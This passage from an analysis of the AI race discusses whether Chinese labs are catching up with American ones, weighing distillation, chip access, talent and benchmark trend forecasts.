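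A crackdown on distillation could provide better evidence of how much it helped Chinese labs. Huxiu lists anti-distillation measures among the reasons Chinese labs were struggling in December. If the lag keeps growing while the labs' chips and staff stay much the same, distillation must have mattered a lot. For now, new American models explain the growing lag equally well.

### Uncounted chips and a known path

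Smuggled and rented chips also weaken the argument that talent narrowed the gap, because they reduce the chip shortage researchers had to overcome. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300, which export controls bar from China.

Chinese labs have also had the easier task of following. Once OpenAI had shown with o1 that models could learn to reason through trial and error, DeepSeek no longer had to wonder whether the approach was worth using its chips on. Chinese labs can now buy some of what they need. Lambert reports that American data companies sell to them, and they may be getting many of the same training environments that American labs use.

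Lambert credits Z.ai's success largely to its close ties with Tsinghua University and its "abundant, eager talent pool", and thinks the company probably uses compute far more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic. Talent may therefore explain why Z.ai and Moonshot can follow US labs so closely, even if it doesn't explain why the lag has stopped shrinking.

### Catching up and overtaking

To overtake the American labs, a Chinese lab would have to reach some level of ability before any of them did. Good evidence of this would be a lead on hard private tests in several fields that lasted through the next round of American releases. First place in front-end coding votes is much weaker evidence. American labs copying a Chinese breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models would also be evidence.

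Forecasts based on score trends conflict. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would pass American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on Epoch AI's. On Epoch AI's index, Z.ai was gaining about 16 points a year, compared with 14 for OpenAI and 18 for Anthropic, or 25 for Anthropic with Mythos Preview included. Z.ai could therefore be catching up with OpenAI while falling further behind Anthropic.

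The time Chinese labs take to match Mythos Preview will be a useful test of whether the gap has narrowed. Trends in July implied that a Chinese model would match it between late December 2026 and early March 2027, nine to 11 months after Anthropic announced it. That would be longer than Chinese labs took to match GPT-5, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3-Codex.
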